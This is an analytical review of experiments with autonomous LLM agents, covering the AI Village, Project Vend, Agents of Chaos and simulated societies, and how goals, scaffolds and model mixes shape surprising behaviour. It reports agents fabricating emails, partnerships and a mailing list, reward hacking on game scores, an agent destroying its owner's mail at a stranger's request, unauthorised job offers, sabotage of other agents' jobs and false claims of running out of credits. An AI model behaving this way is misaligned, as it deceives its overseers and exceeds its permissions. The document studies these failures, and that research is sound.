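AI Digest regularly lets the agents pick their own goals for a week. In August 2025, they spent most of the week documenting platform bugs that were probably their own mistakes, according to AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*. In October they made generative art, news digests and a bot that fetched NASA's picture of the day. In December they documented supposed bugs again until a staff member reminded them that most were user error, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025).

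In February 2026, the agents chose projects about the Village itself. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) recounts how they built an archive and an interactive timeline of 487 events from the Village's history, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays in two days about working with other agents. Their choice was not entirely free, because the opening message described the coming retirement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 293 days in the Village, which may have suggested a historical project, and urged the agents not to sleep, wait or monitor.

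*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) repeated the free choice more systematically, running each of six models three times. The prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns: carrying out projects, running experiments on the agent's own thinking, and philosophizing about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 carried out projects in every run, and Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized in every run. The other three models varied between runs. If the runs had fallen into patterns at random, in the same overall proportions, three or more models would have shown a single pattern in all their runs only about 3% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure implies, because Szeider appears to have defined the patterns after seeing the runs. It still suggests that repeating a free choice with the same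 model may mostly produce the same kind of behavior.

Longer runs of one model can differ in their details. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put thirteen identical Claude Opus 4.7 agents each on its own copy of a simulated island for thirty hours. The agents had a few objects to carry, stack and throw, and a prompt that described them as curious and easily bored but gave them no task. Most climbed the island's platforms, but one never did, and instead drew figures on the ground with blocks in 25 consecutive hourly sessions. Six agents discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the designers did not know their simulator allowed, so a single run would have had about an even chance of revealing it. Thirteen runs give a rough frequency, which the Village's free-choice weeks cannot, and because the world is sealed, they put no bystanders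 at risk.

### One week with two different goals

For the week of June 8, 2026, the Village's staff split the agents between two chat rooms. The four in #best had to organize an event, while the eleven in #rest had to surprise each other. According to AI Digest (2026), the #best agents booked a venue in San Francisco and drew 15 people, after more than 70 had said they would come. Most of their work was ordinary logistics. The oddest moments came on the night of the event, when three agents confidently identified a coat hanger as a knife, a piece of cloth and a blank white rectangle.

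The second group behaved much more strangely. Claude Opus 4.5 published 44 numbered fragments and then stopped until the next day, and the other agents decided that the silence was deliberate. DeepSeek-V3.2's commands kept returning an error, and it worked with Gemini 3.1 Pro to develop an elaborate theory of constraints based on this limitation. By the end of the event, the group's gallery held 253 web pages.

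The comparison does not show that the vaguer goal produced more surprises, because the groups differed in more than their goals. The staff had not assigned agents to the rooms at random. According to AI Village's FAQ, #best holds the most capable model from each leading developer, plus the best open-source one, and #rest holds all the others. #rest also had almost three times as many agents at the start, so it had more chances to do something odd. An experienced event organizer helped #best and probably kept it on track. The groups were also not independent, since agents in #rest could read the other room's messages and much of their gallery was about the event.

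Each goal also lasted only one week, and nobody used the same rules to count surprises in both rooms. A better test would assign agents to the two goals at random, match the groups in size and outside help, and prevent contact between them. It would then repeat the trial from fresh starting states with the goals swapped.

### When agents wait for instructions

An agent given a vague goal may do nothing with it. In *Agents of Chaos*, the passivity that surprised Shapira and colleagues persisted even when they told an agent to act autonomously. Besides the scheduling faults, one possible cause is the default prompt of OpenClaw, the framework they used. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), whose experiment was also built on OpenClaw, found that several defaults discourage independent activity. For example, the framework presents the agent as an assistant and encourages it to stay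 silent unless someone addresses it.

They removed or reversed these defaults, and over about twelve weeks their six agents shifted from mostly reactive to spontaneous behavior. But they also gave the agents a new memory system and a budget, treated running out of budget as death, and kept changing the software during the run, so the altered defaults are only one possible cause of the shift.

In the experiments that produced busy, self-directed agents (the Village, Szeider's experiment and Cloos and colleagues' island), the software keeps prompting the agent for another step. Agents of Chaos used a weaker prompt, a check-in every 30 minutes on whether anything needed attention, and the agent could answer that nothing did. An open-ended goal probably needs a scaffold that keeps prompting the agent for its next action.

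### Hopeless goals and the pressure of reward

Unattainable goals might produce surprising behavior if agents keep pursuing them. *The Troy Moment* (2026) argues that when an agent keeps trying after the legitimate routes have run out, ordinary work can turn into a search for loopholes. The AI Village's experience seems to contradict this. Its agents had hopeless goals such as reducing global poverty and suffering, and its team reports that none of them turned to desperate strategies or exceeded their permitted limits.

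"Out of bounds" needs qualifying, because some of the fabricated emails that Tekofsky describes came from the poverty goal, for which Claude agents invented partnerships with charities. This was dishonest, and the staff later restricted unsolicited messages. But it looks more like the exaggeration Claude agents showed on other goals than like desperation. In the suffering week, the agents admitted that they had failed to reach people, and Claude Opus 4.8 stopped a plan to publish "translations" that were still in English.

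The team hypothesizes that impossible goals do not push the Village's agents into a state of "despair" that leads to misconduct, since the agents are not under reward pressure. Nobody rewards or selects them for succeeding, and they probably know this. The team contrasts the Village with an incident OpenAI reported in August 2026, in which agents mostly had impossible tasks. OpenAI attributes that incident primarily to reward hacking, meaning scoring well in ways that defeat a task's purpose.

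To support the hypothesis, the team points to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which struggled on both easy and hard tasks. They suggest that being a long-running agent was itself an impossible task for this model, and report that its despair pushed it into misalignment. This might show that despair leads to misconduct, but it is a problem for the claim about reward, because nobody was rewarding Gemini 2.5 Pro either.

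Another version of the hypothesis is that the pressure comes from the model's training. MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026) describes a proposal by the writer Nostalgebraist that a prompt may trigger score-seeking when it resembles a graded exercise, with cues such as a checkable task, a short time limit, an explicit goal and a prominent score. The poverty goal had few of these cues, while "beat as many games as you can" had more, and it was the goal on which agents ran up arithmetic scores. This fits the proposal, though the two goals differed in many other ways.

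The difference may also have nothing to do with reward. An agent trying to reduce poverty can always write another page or email another charity, while an agent that must pass an impossible test soon runs out of legitimate things to try. The Village's agents also have always-on safeguards and a help-desk address, both of which could make desperate measures less likely.

Impossible coding tasks offer a way to separate these explanations. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. The agent can cheat to make that test pass, or it can honestly fail the test or write "ABORT" and explain why. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses similar tasks but varies how much pressure from failure the agent faces, and whether a notice warns that a human will review its changes. One set of 240 trials cost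 $20.56, or about nine cents each. Researchers could test the Village team's hypothesis by varying only whether the agent expects its success to affect a grade or its chances of being used again. They could then test the other explanation by adding a version with endless legitimate work.

### Deciding whether an agent failed

When a goal is vague, it can be hard to tell whether an agent is pursuing it, because nobody has agreed what it means. The GPT agents that built infrastructure for the election may have abandoned the goal or served it. Measuring drift also requires a fixed objective. If an agent's work changes halfway through a vague goal, the agent may have drifted or found a better interpretation. Staff can decide which afterwards, as they did with the arithmetic, but they are then judging the agent against an intention they had not fully stated.

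A good compromise is a vague goal with a few firm limits. After the arithmetic episode, the Village's next gaming goal was to beat the hardest game possible without using code or solvers. The agents still had to decide what "hardest" meant, but using a solver was now a clear violation. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 beat twelve games, while DeepSeek-V3.2 received six automated reminders that it was not playing. Limits work best when they rule out serious harm or a trick that is already familiar. A spending cap and a ban on unapproved messages to strangers are obvious choices, especially since the Village's agents once sent unwanted emails as "acts of kindness". Each further limit rules out some behavior that might have been surprising, and enough limits turn the goal into a precise task.

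The designers' list of predictions should include the interpretations of the goal they expect, what would count as abandoning each one, and how likely each is, with a probability for "something else". If they give "something else" 5% and the agent does something unlisted, the result scores 4.3 bits of Shannon surprise. They could also ask the agent to record its own interpretation and stopping point at the start, so that they can measure later drift against it. Writing these down might itself reduce drift, so it would be better to ask in only half the runs.

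## How much structure and permission to give the agents

A loose goal lets an agent choose its methods, but the scaffold determines which methods are available. Designers might keep the scaffold minimal so that the agent shows more of its own tendencies. "Minimal" can mean few tools and procedures made for the task, few restrictions on what the agent may do, or few human interventions during the run, and designers can set each of these separately. In the second phase of Project Vend, for example, the shopkeeping agent had many new tools but still could not buy anything without a person.

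### How each kind of freedom affects yield

An agent with few task-specific tools has to work out its own method. Binksmith gives the example of Pokémon, for which some developers built harnesses with navigation tools. Models play far better with these tools, but it becomes hard to tell how much of the problem the programmer solved. Required procedures can also hide behavior. If a shop agent has to look up its costs before quoting a price, researchers won't see whether it would otherwise have guessed them.

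An agent with few restrictions can do things that nobody anticipated. In the CRUX App Store trial, about $975 of the $1,000 cost went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. Partway through, without being asked to save money, the agent started delegating the checks to subagents and keeping shorter memory files. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. Kapoor and colleagues write that changes to the scaffold could have cut the cost by an order of magnitude. If they had made those changes first, they might not have seen the agent cut costs on its own.

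When people rarely intervene, odd behavior has time to develop. But rules about asking for help can also affect what the agent does. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for human input. They suspect this encouraged it to invent a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one.

A scaffold that is too thin makes surprising behavior harder to find, because an agent stuck on a login form never reaches the situations where it might do something interesting. Suppose a task has ten routine obstacles and the agent gets past each with probability 0.9. It then reaches the end in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of runs. If a behavior occurs in 20% of the runs that get that far, ten runs have a 51% chance of producing it at least once. Tools that raise the chance of passing each obstacle to 0.99 would take the agent to the end in 90% of runs and raise the chance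 of seeing the behavior in ten runs to 86%.

Some agents in the Village hardly got started. Tekofsky reports that AI Digest retired xAI's Grok 4 because the model couldn't work out how to call the tools. For most of two weeks, misclicks kept Gemini 2.5 Pro from listing a product for sale.

### The AI Village's general-purpose scaffold

The Village's scaffold has few task-specific tools. According to Binksmith, the staff's part of the prompt contains only basic information about the agent's situation and tools and a reminder of the current goal. Each agent has access to the group chat, a Linux computer on which it can install any application, Google and GitHub accounts, and a way to publish websites. The agents need approval before contacting strangers, but their permissions are otherwise broad.

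The staff send a message to start each goal and perhaps one to four steering messages during a 20-hour week. They also step in when a technical fault needs fixing or when an agent is understandably confused because the staff forgot to explain something.

Even this scaffold has needed changes for particular models. Gemini agents get reminders to look up an element's coordinates before clicking it and never to call two tools at once. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so it has only a command line and a script for using Gmail. Kozobarich describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. The Village eventually added an automatic nudge for idle agents. A low count of human messages can understate how much steering the agents receive, because the software also steers them.

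Reducing human help can also limit what agents accomplish. The Village raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025, when viewers could join the chat, but only $510 in 2026, when they couldn't, even though the 2026 agents were more capable. AI Village attributes the drop mainly to less excitement among viewers, partly because they could no longer join in and partly because AI agents had become less of a novelty, so comparing the two totals doesn't isolate the effect of practical help.

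AI Digest also checked whether its general scaffold was limiting the models. It added a second Claude Opus 4.5 to the Village, in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Binksmith writes that the two seemed about equally competent and that staff noticed no major difference over four months. He concludes that the Village scaffold is unlikely to limit the models much, at least compared with the best general-purpose alternatives.

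That is reasonable for this model, since people who watched both agents for months would probably have noticed if one kept failing at things the other could do. But there was only one agent in each scaffold, Binksmith reports no scores, and the agents could learn from each other in the chat. The result may not apply to weaker models, which have struggled most with the Village's tools.

The comparison also concerned competence, and two equally competent agents can still behave differently. In the Village's saboteur game, the other agents voted out the one running in Claude Code after a technical failure. Kozobarich does not say what failed, so we can't tell whether the scaffold was responsible. To compare how much surprising behavior each scaffold produces, researchers would need to run several separate copies of the model in each one, working on the same goals.

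### What more structure did to Project Vend

Project Vend, by contrast, added structure after its shop lost money in the first phase under Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 took over as the shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius. Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item, and a web browser for comparing prices and suppliers. It could also set itself reminders, collect feedback through online forms, and create payment links to collect customers' money before ordering.

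Anthropic also made Claudius follow procedures. When someone requested a new product, it had to use its research tools to check the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the changes that helped most.

Two more agents joined the business. Seymour Cash, the "CEO", ran on the same model as Claudius. It set sales targets for Claudius and received Claudius's reports in a Slack channel for the agents. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each one gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic suspects the business may have made money in spite of its CEO. Clothius, which designed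 and ordered custom merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even as the business added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to New York and London. The added structure doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the models were also newer. Anthropic adjusted the setup throughout and says there was no clean break between the phases. Its employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine that made tungsten cubes easier to sell at a profit. A fairer test would also run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones, several times each and with similar customers.

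Claudius remained too eager to please. During a vote on the CEO's name, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a staff member persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for it. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO, and Anthropic's staff had to restore Cash to the job. Claudius also tried to hire a person who had reported shoplifting as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage and which it had no authority to offer. Claudius and Cash were also ready to agree in advance on a price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

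Claudius and Cash sometimes chatted all night, with messages about "eternal transcendence". This was new to the shop because Claudius had no other agent to talk to in the first phase. It was not a complete surprise, since Anthropic had already described a similar tendency in its safety documentation for the Claude 4 models. More aggressive prompting eventually solved the problem.

More structure can prevent some surprises and create others. Prescribing a step probably makes behavior at that step more predictable, as with Claudius's prices, but adding a tool or colleague creates new situations, some of which led to new oddities in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic did not count surprises in either phase, so we can only guess whether the total went up or down.

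### Surprises that come from poor tools

When an agent operates an ordinary computer by clicking, researchers can mistake trouble with the tools for something more interesting. In the Village's 2025 merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a "Publish" button that didn't work, a drawing program that opened whenever it tried to continue, and a folder it could no longer reach. It then published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* is the agent's own account, with corrections by the Village staff, who found that most of the bugs it reported were its own misclicks, caused by misusing the tool that finds an element's coordinates. Its terminal had also had a real fault.

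*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz) describes a week in which Gemini 2.5 Pro led the other agents in documenting 26 supposed bugs. The staff restarted the computer and explained the mistake, but the bug reports continued. On another occasion, Gemini 3 Pro did not accept a staff member's explanation and asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the faults, but they could not be reproduced. The belief that the environment was broken also spread to Claude agents, which stopped attempting some tasks as a result.

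By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had concluded that an adversary was blocking its network connection. AI Digest asked all the other agents to help it. According to the Claude-written summary in AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a connection test and a simulated software installation both worked, and Gemini 2.5 Pro retracted the theory. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the correction was still in the agent's memory a week later. But the agent was no better at its tasks and was again blaming its misclicks on bugs.

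The broken computer was mostly a false surprise, but the agent's persistent misreading of its own errors was a real one. Shapira and colleagues draw a related distinction between contingent failures, which better engineering would probably fix, and fundamental ones, which may require a different kind of agent. Some problems involve both. For example, engineers can give an agent a private workspace, but the agent may still not understand who can see what it writes elsewhere. They consider prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, to be fundamental, because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text.

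One of their best-known cases has both layers. A researcher called Natalie gave a fictional password to Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, so Natalie asked it to delete the email, but Shapira and colleagues had not set up a tool for that. When Natalie kept pressing, Ash proposed a "nuclear" option of resetting its email account. After she approved this twice, Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone. With a deletion tool, Ash would probably have removed one message. It might still have destroyed its owner's data because someone else asked, which is more worrying.

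Readers could object that the team ignored the security advice for OpenClaw, which is not meant for agents that several people can instruct. The team acknowledges this and calls its system homebrewed. The results are therefore weaker evidence about properly configured agents, but people do deploy agents with missing tools and careless settings, so it is still useful to know how a model copes with those conditions.

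Contingent failures may be less common in long tasks. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) studies agents that try to break into computer systems to test their security. On a benchmark whose tasks typically take one to three steps, it classifies 68% of failures as fixable with better tooling. On another, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps across several machines, it classifies 79% as persisting regardless of tooling. These classifications rely on reading what the agents did, and an actual repair had a smaller effect. Adding missing documentation to one agent raised its completion rate on the shorter tasks from 27% to 38%, which eliminated only about 15% of its failures. Documentation is only one part of tooling, so both figures could be right, but researchers should still try a repair before concluding that a failure was only a tool problem.

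### Repairing the tool and running again

Researchers can test whether a behavior depended on a faulty tool by restarting the agent several times from a point before the fault first mattered, with the tool repaired in some runs and left faulty in others. This requires a saved copy of the agent's computer, memory and recent messages from that point. If the behavior appears only with the faulty tool, it probably depended on the fault. If it appears about equally often in both sets of runs, the fault was not necessary.

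One rerun with the tool repaired isn't enough, because a model can act differently each time. If the behavior occurs in half of all continuations whether or not the tool works, a single rerun has a 50% chance of not showing it, which would wrongly suggest that the broken tool caused it. The chance that five reruns would all fail to show it is only about 3%.

The starting point of a rerun also matters. If Gemini 2.5 Pro restarts with notes attributing its earlier misclicks to the system, it may keep blaming the system because of those notes. The agent kept its memory through the Village's repairs, so they show only that the behavior continued after the fixes. Researchers also cannot restore Apple's review queue or a customer's mood to its earlier state, so they may have to replace outside services with simulations, which makes the rerun less realistic.

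Researchers can also break a working tool on purpose. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injects four kinds of fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a returned value that is wrong but looks normal. It compares the outcome with the same model's result on a run without faults, and records whether the agent noticed the problem and changed its next action. Researchers who suspect that a fault caused a surprising behavior could inject that fault into fresh runs and see whether the behavior returns. Silent faults deserve particular attention because the agent gets no error message. In one such case, DeepSeek-V3.2 said it had posted comments that its tool had never posted.

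Dry runs are a cheaper way to catch such faults early. Kapoor and colleagues did two before their App Store trial, without submitting an app, and fixed several problems. Setting up the environment took about eight hours of work and $50 in model costs. During the main run, they recorded the reason for each of the five interventions. Four were due to Apple's rules or infrastructure problems, and the fifth was needed because the agent had forgotten where its credentials were. They counted a crash of the agent software as an infrastructure problem but said this was a judgment call, so readers can classify it differently.

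### Wide permissions on isolated machines

Better tools and wider permissions also let an agent use more resources and do more damage. The agents in Agents of Chaos had an unrestricted command line and could rewrite their own operating instructions, and some had administrator rights. Some agents responded to brief requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition, then reported success. Shapira and colleagues write that, on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, their agents took actions suited to level 4 but had the understanding of level 2. An agent at level 3 would recognize when a task was beyond it and hand it to a person. Shapira and colleagues doubt that scaffolding alone can close the gap between what their agents could do and what they understood.

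They limited the damage by running each agent on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from their personal ones. On a personal computer, OpenClaw can reach all local files, passwords and services by default. On the virtual machine, an owner could grant access only to selected services and could, for example, let the agent read a calendar but not change it. The agent could still install software, run code and break things inside the virtual machine. The Village's separate computers offer some of the same protection. When Gemini 2.5 Pro planned to dismantle its firewall in June 2026, the main thing at risk was probably its own machine, so the staff could let the other agents try to talk it out of the plan.

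Running an agent on a separate machine does not limit what it does through its accounts. Ash published researchers' names without their consent, and deleting its virtual machine would not have undone that. An isolated agent can also run up a large bill for model use, so it needs a spending cap.

A good arrangement is to let agents do almost anything inside the machine but require a person's approval for the few actions that could do lasting harm outside it. Project Vend did this for purchases, the Village does it for messages to strangers, and in the App Store trial a person had to approve the public release. Researchers see more surprising behavior this way than if they remove the tools altogether. An agent that asks to send a fabricated claim has already shown the behavior, and the request is in the logs even if nobody outside receives the message. However, if the message isn't sent, researchers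 can't see how the agent would have handled the reply.

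## Mixing models from several developers

Most studies of agent behavior use the same model for every agent, according to *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026). Mixing models could produce more surprises because different models have different habits. The models also react to each other, which can lead to events that no single model would produce.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of models. A group of *k* models contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 models form 6 pairs and 27 form 351. These pairs may not all interact, however, and larger groups have less time for each pair. If every agent works the same hours, going from 4 agents to 27 leaves about a ninth as many agent-hours per pair. It also gives the staff far more to read.

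Agents may also do less in a larger group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated teams of researchers who each had an agent to run their jobs, with a shared budget too small for all of them. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, compared with only 10% in teams of sixteen, so the average number of active agents per team fell from 2.6 to 1.6. The larger teams faced different scenarios, which may explain part of the drop.

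### Different habits

Models responded differently to the same rules in the Village's saboteur game. Besides Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal, Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage anything and DeepSeek became paranoid. In other tasks, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once when the goal was an empty inbox, and during a chess game it seemed to believe that a tired human who needed coffee was operating its computer. But some of these behaviors may be specific to one instance and its memories rather than typical of the model.

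The shared-budget simulation is better evidence because it repeated each scenario many times. On average, GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did, so researchers who ran only Opus 5 would not have seen this behavior.

El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, compared groups of different models with groups of copies of one model. The agents discussed a fictional project, such as a food delivery app, and two AI judges coded their messages for behaviors such as leading and agreeing. On a scale where 1 means the same mix of behaviors, the similarity between agents' profiles averaged 0.56 in mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some difference is expected because the mixed groups contained different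 models. The mixed groups also included a model that returned only error messages because its host had shut it down, and the groups of copies had no such member to react to.

When El Kandoussi ran each model alone, only 4.2% of messages showed any of the coded behaviors, compared with 64.3% in the mixed groups. Testing models alone would therefore miss most of their social behavior. The difference doesn't show that the group gave the models new personalities, because an agent can hardly agree with others when it is alone. When agents saw each other's real model names instead of neutral labels, the similarity rose to 0.77. The Village's agents go by their model names, which may make them less varied. Neutral names are an easy precaution unless researchers want to study how models react to each other's reputations.

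Mixing models from several developers doesn't guarantee variety. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combined different models in simulated code generation, hiring and peer review, and still found the failures that copies of one model had shared. A simpler way to add variety is to give copies of one model different prompts. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine copies of OpenAI's Sol completed an average of 6.00 of eight jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each copy saw a different number in its prompt, but fell to 5.12 when all nine saw the same number.

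### The contact list that never existed

The Village's best-known interaction began with the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. By then the four agents were o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 had already made up a budget and a phone when it invented a mailing list of 93 people. It told Sonnet to look up the list, but Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The empty file probably made it seem that a real list had gone missing.

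All four agents searched for the list for four days, even though viewers, who could still post in the chat, repeatedly told them it had never existed. According to the Claude-written summary in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file's contents, for files that weren't there. Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Sonnet's version added three venue contacts, and o3 later included some local media outlets.

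A staff member eventually told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated the data and that they had all then recorded it in their memories. They accepted that there was no list. They were working two hours a day, so the search took each agent more than eight hours, or over 32 agent-hours in total. The event still took place, with 23 people in a San Francisco park.

AI Digest attributes the episode to o3 hallucinating more than the other models, which tended to take its claims at face value and save them as facts. That is plausible, but nobody ran the same goal with four copies of o3 or with only Claude agents. Four copies of o3 might have believed one another just as readily. The episode shows that a false belief can spread between models from different developers, but not that mixing developers was necessary for it to spread.

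The saboteur game produced another event that depended on more than one agent. Kozobarich describes how DeepSeek examined badly indented code by GPT-5, read the irregular spaces as the letters E and G, and reported a possible hidden reference to eggs. The code contained no such reference, but the Village voted GPT-5 out.

### Copying in a gaming contest

Useful ideas can spread in the same way. In the August 2025 gaming contest, the seven agents announced in the chat which games they were playing. Binksmith reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up on chess, solitaire, sudoku and Minesweeper before following Claude Opus 4 to 2048, which needs only four keys. Sonnet's best score was slightly higher than Opus 4's. Grok 4 briefly copied GPT-5's choice of Minesweeper. Tekofsky concludes that copying gave agents higher totals than they would have reached alone.

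The Village's staff also ran the goal without letting agents share information in the chat, and the agents then stuck with whichever game they had landed on first. This is useful evidence because the staff deliberately changed how the agents communicated, but it shows the effect of communication, not of mixing models. Tekofsky also doesn't give the scores or the number of reruns. The original results are uncertain too, because Binksmith counted no completed games, while the Claude-written summary in AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* lists two for Claude Opus 4.1.

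Copying can reduce the amount of surprising behavior in an experiment even when it improves scores. It got some agents away from games they couldn't play, but several of them ended up playing the same game, 2048. Researchers who want variety could keep the agents apart for the first day or two and then open the chat.

### When a group is worth paying for

A group of agents may not be worth running if the aim is simply to achieve a goal. In the Village's few single-agent trials, Tekofsky writes, one agent was typically about as effective as the whole group. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on 260 configurations with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. But a group can show behavior that a single agent can't, such as one agent persuading three others to search for an imaginary list.

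The Village now limits some of these interactions by splitting its agents between two rooms, #best and #rest. Binksmith explains that this shows how the best models interact without distraction from less capable ones, and lets the staff compare the two groups. With four agents in one room and eleven in the other, 44 of the 105 possible pairs no longer share a chat. Each of those pairs combines a leading model with an older or weaker one, so the split makes it harder to see whether a capable agent would correct a weaker one's false belief or adopt it. The separation isn't complete, since AI Digest let all the agents meet in a common room at the end of one game-testing week.

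### Five simulated societies

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared a mixed group with groups of copies over a longer period. The researchers work at Emergence AI, which built a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Each version of the town had ten agents with roles such as explorer or conflict mediator. The agents had to keep up their energy to survive, and could pass laws with 70% approval. Four versions each used a single model for all ten agents. The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. The trials were meant to last 15 days. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's own announcement, *Emergence World*.

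| Town | Survivors out of ten | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | Agents cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favor |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crime kept rising, and agents developed elaborate shared stories with no basis in the simulation |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Everyone died within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Agents neglected their own survival and died within seven days |
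| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Agents voted more than in any other town and often disagreed |

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and say the broad outcomes were consistent, but they report only one representative run for each town and don't say how many they did. The counts are also unreliable. Their paper attributes 237 crimes to the mixed town instead of 352, and gives both 28 and 56 as the number of fires that one agent, Flora, set there.

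Emergence AI claims that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, learned coercive behavior from other models. It bases this on a single episode. Flora, which ran on Gemini, burned down the home of a Claude agent called Kade and twice burned the library. Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed no other violations. A single retaliation against an agent that had burned down its home is weak evidence that Kade had adopted its neighbors' norms.

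Kade's clean record in the Claude town is weak evidence of a difference between the towns, because Kade took only 1,826 actions there, compared with 4,122 in the mixed town. If such an episode happened on average once in 4,122 actions, Kade would have had a 64% chance of avoiding one in the Claude town. The difference is more convincing because the other nine Claude agents there also committed no crimes, although nobody had burned down their homes.

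Grok's behavior changed much more. Violations made up 4.6% of its agents' actions in the Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbors restrained the Grok agents. But Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, and the conflict mediator, which was told to "manufacture productive conflict", ran on Gemini. Roles and events clearly mattered, because Flora and one other Gemini agent committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 recorded crimes, while the third Gemini agent committed three. A better test would rotate the models through the roles.

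The town's rules also make its crime rates a poor guide to ordinary behavior. The prompt prohibited violence but listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence. The arson tool's description reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models than the developers' best and say that the results aren't a ranking of the models. Nevertheless, the headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) called Claude the safest. The Claude town had no crimes, but it had more confirmed deception than any other. In 18 cases, its agents claimed to have run out of credits when the ledger showed they hadn't.

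For finding surprising behavior, the mixed town's variety is more relevant than its crime rate. Its agents used 12 of the 20 available relationship labels, while the Gemini agents used nine and the Claude agents five. In the mixed town, 82% of the standard tools were used by at least three agents, compared with 77% in the Gemini town and 73% in the Claude town. This fits the idea that mixing models broadens behavior. But the differences in tool use are modest, each town has only one reported run, and a new tool or relationship label isn't necessarily surprising.

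### Surprises from copies of one model

Identical models can also behave unexpectedly in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the other 73, the average would be $1,445.

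Teams generally gave up more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. So how a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is a poor guide to how its teams will behave on another task.

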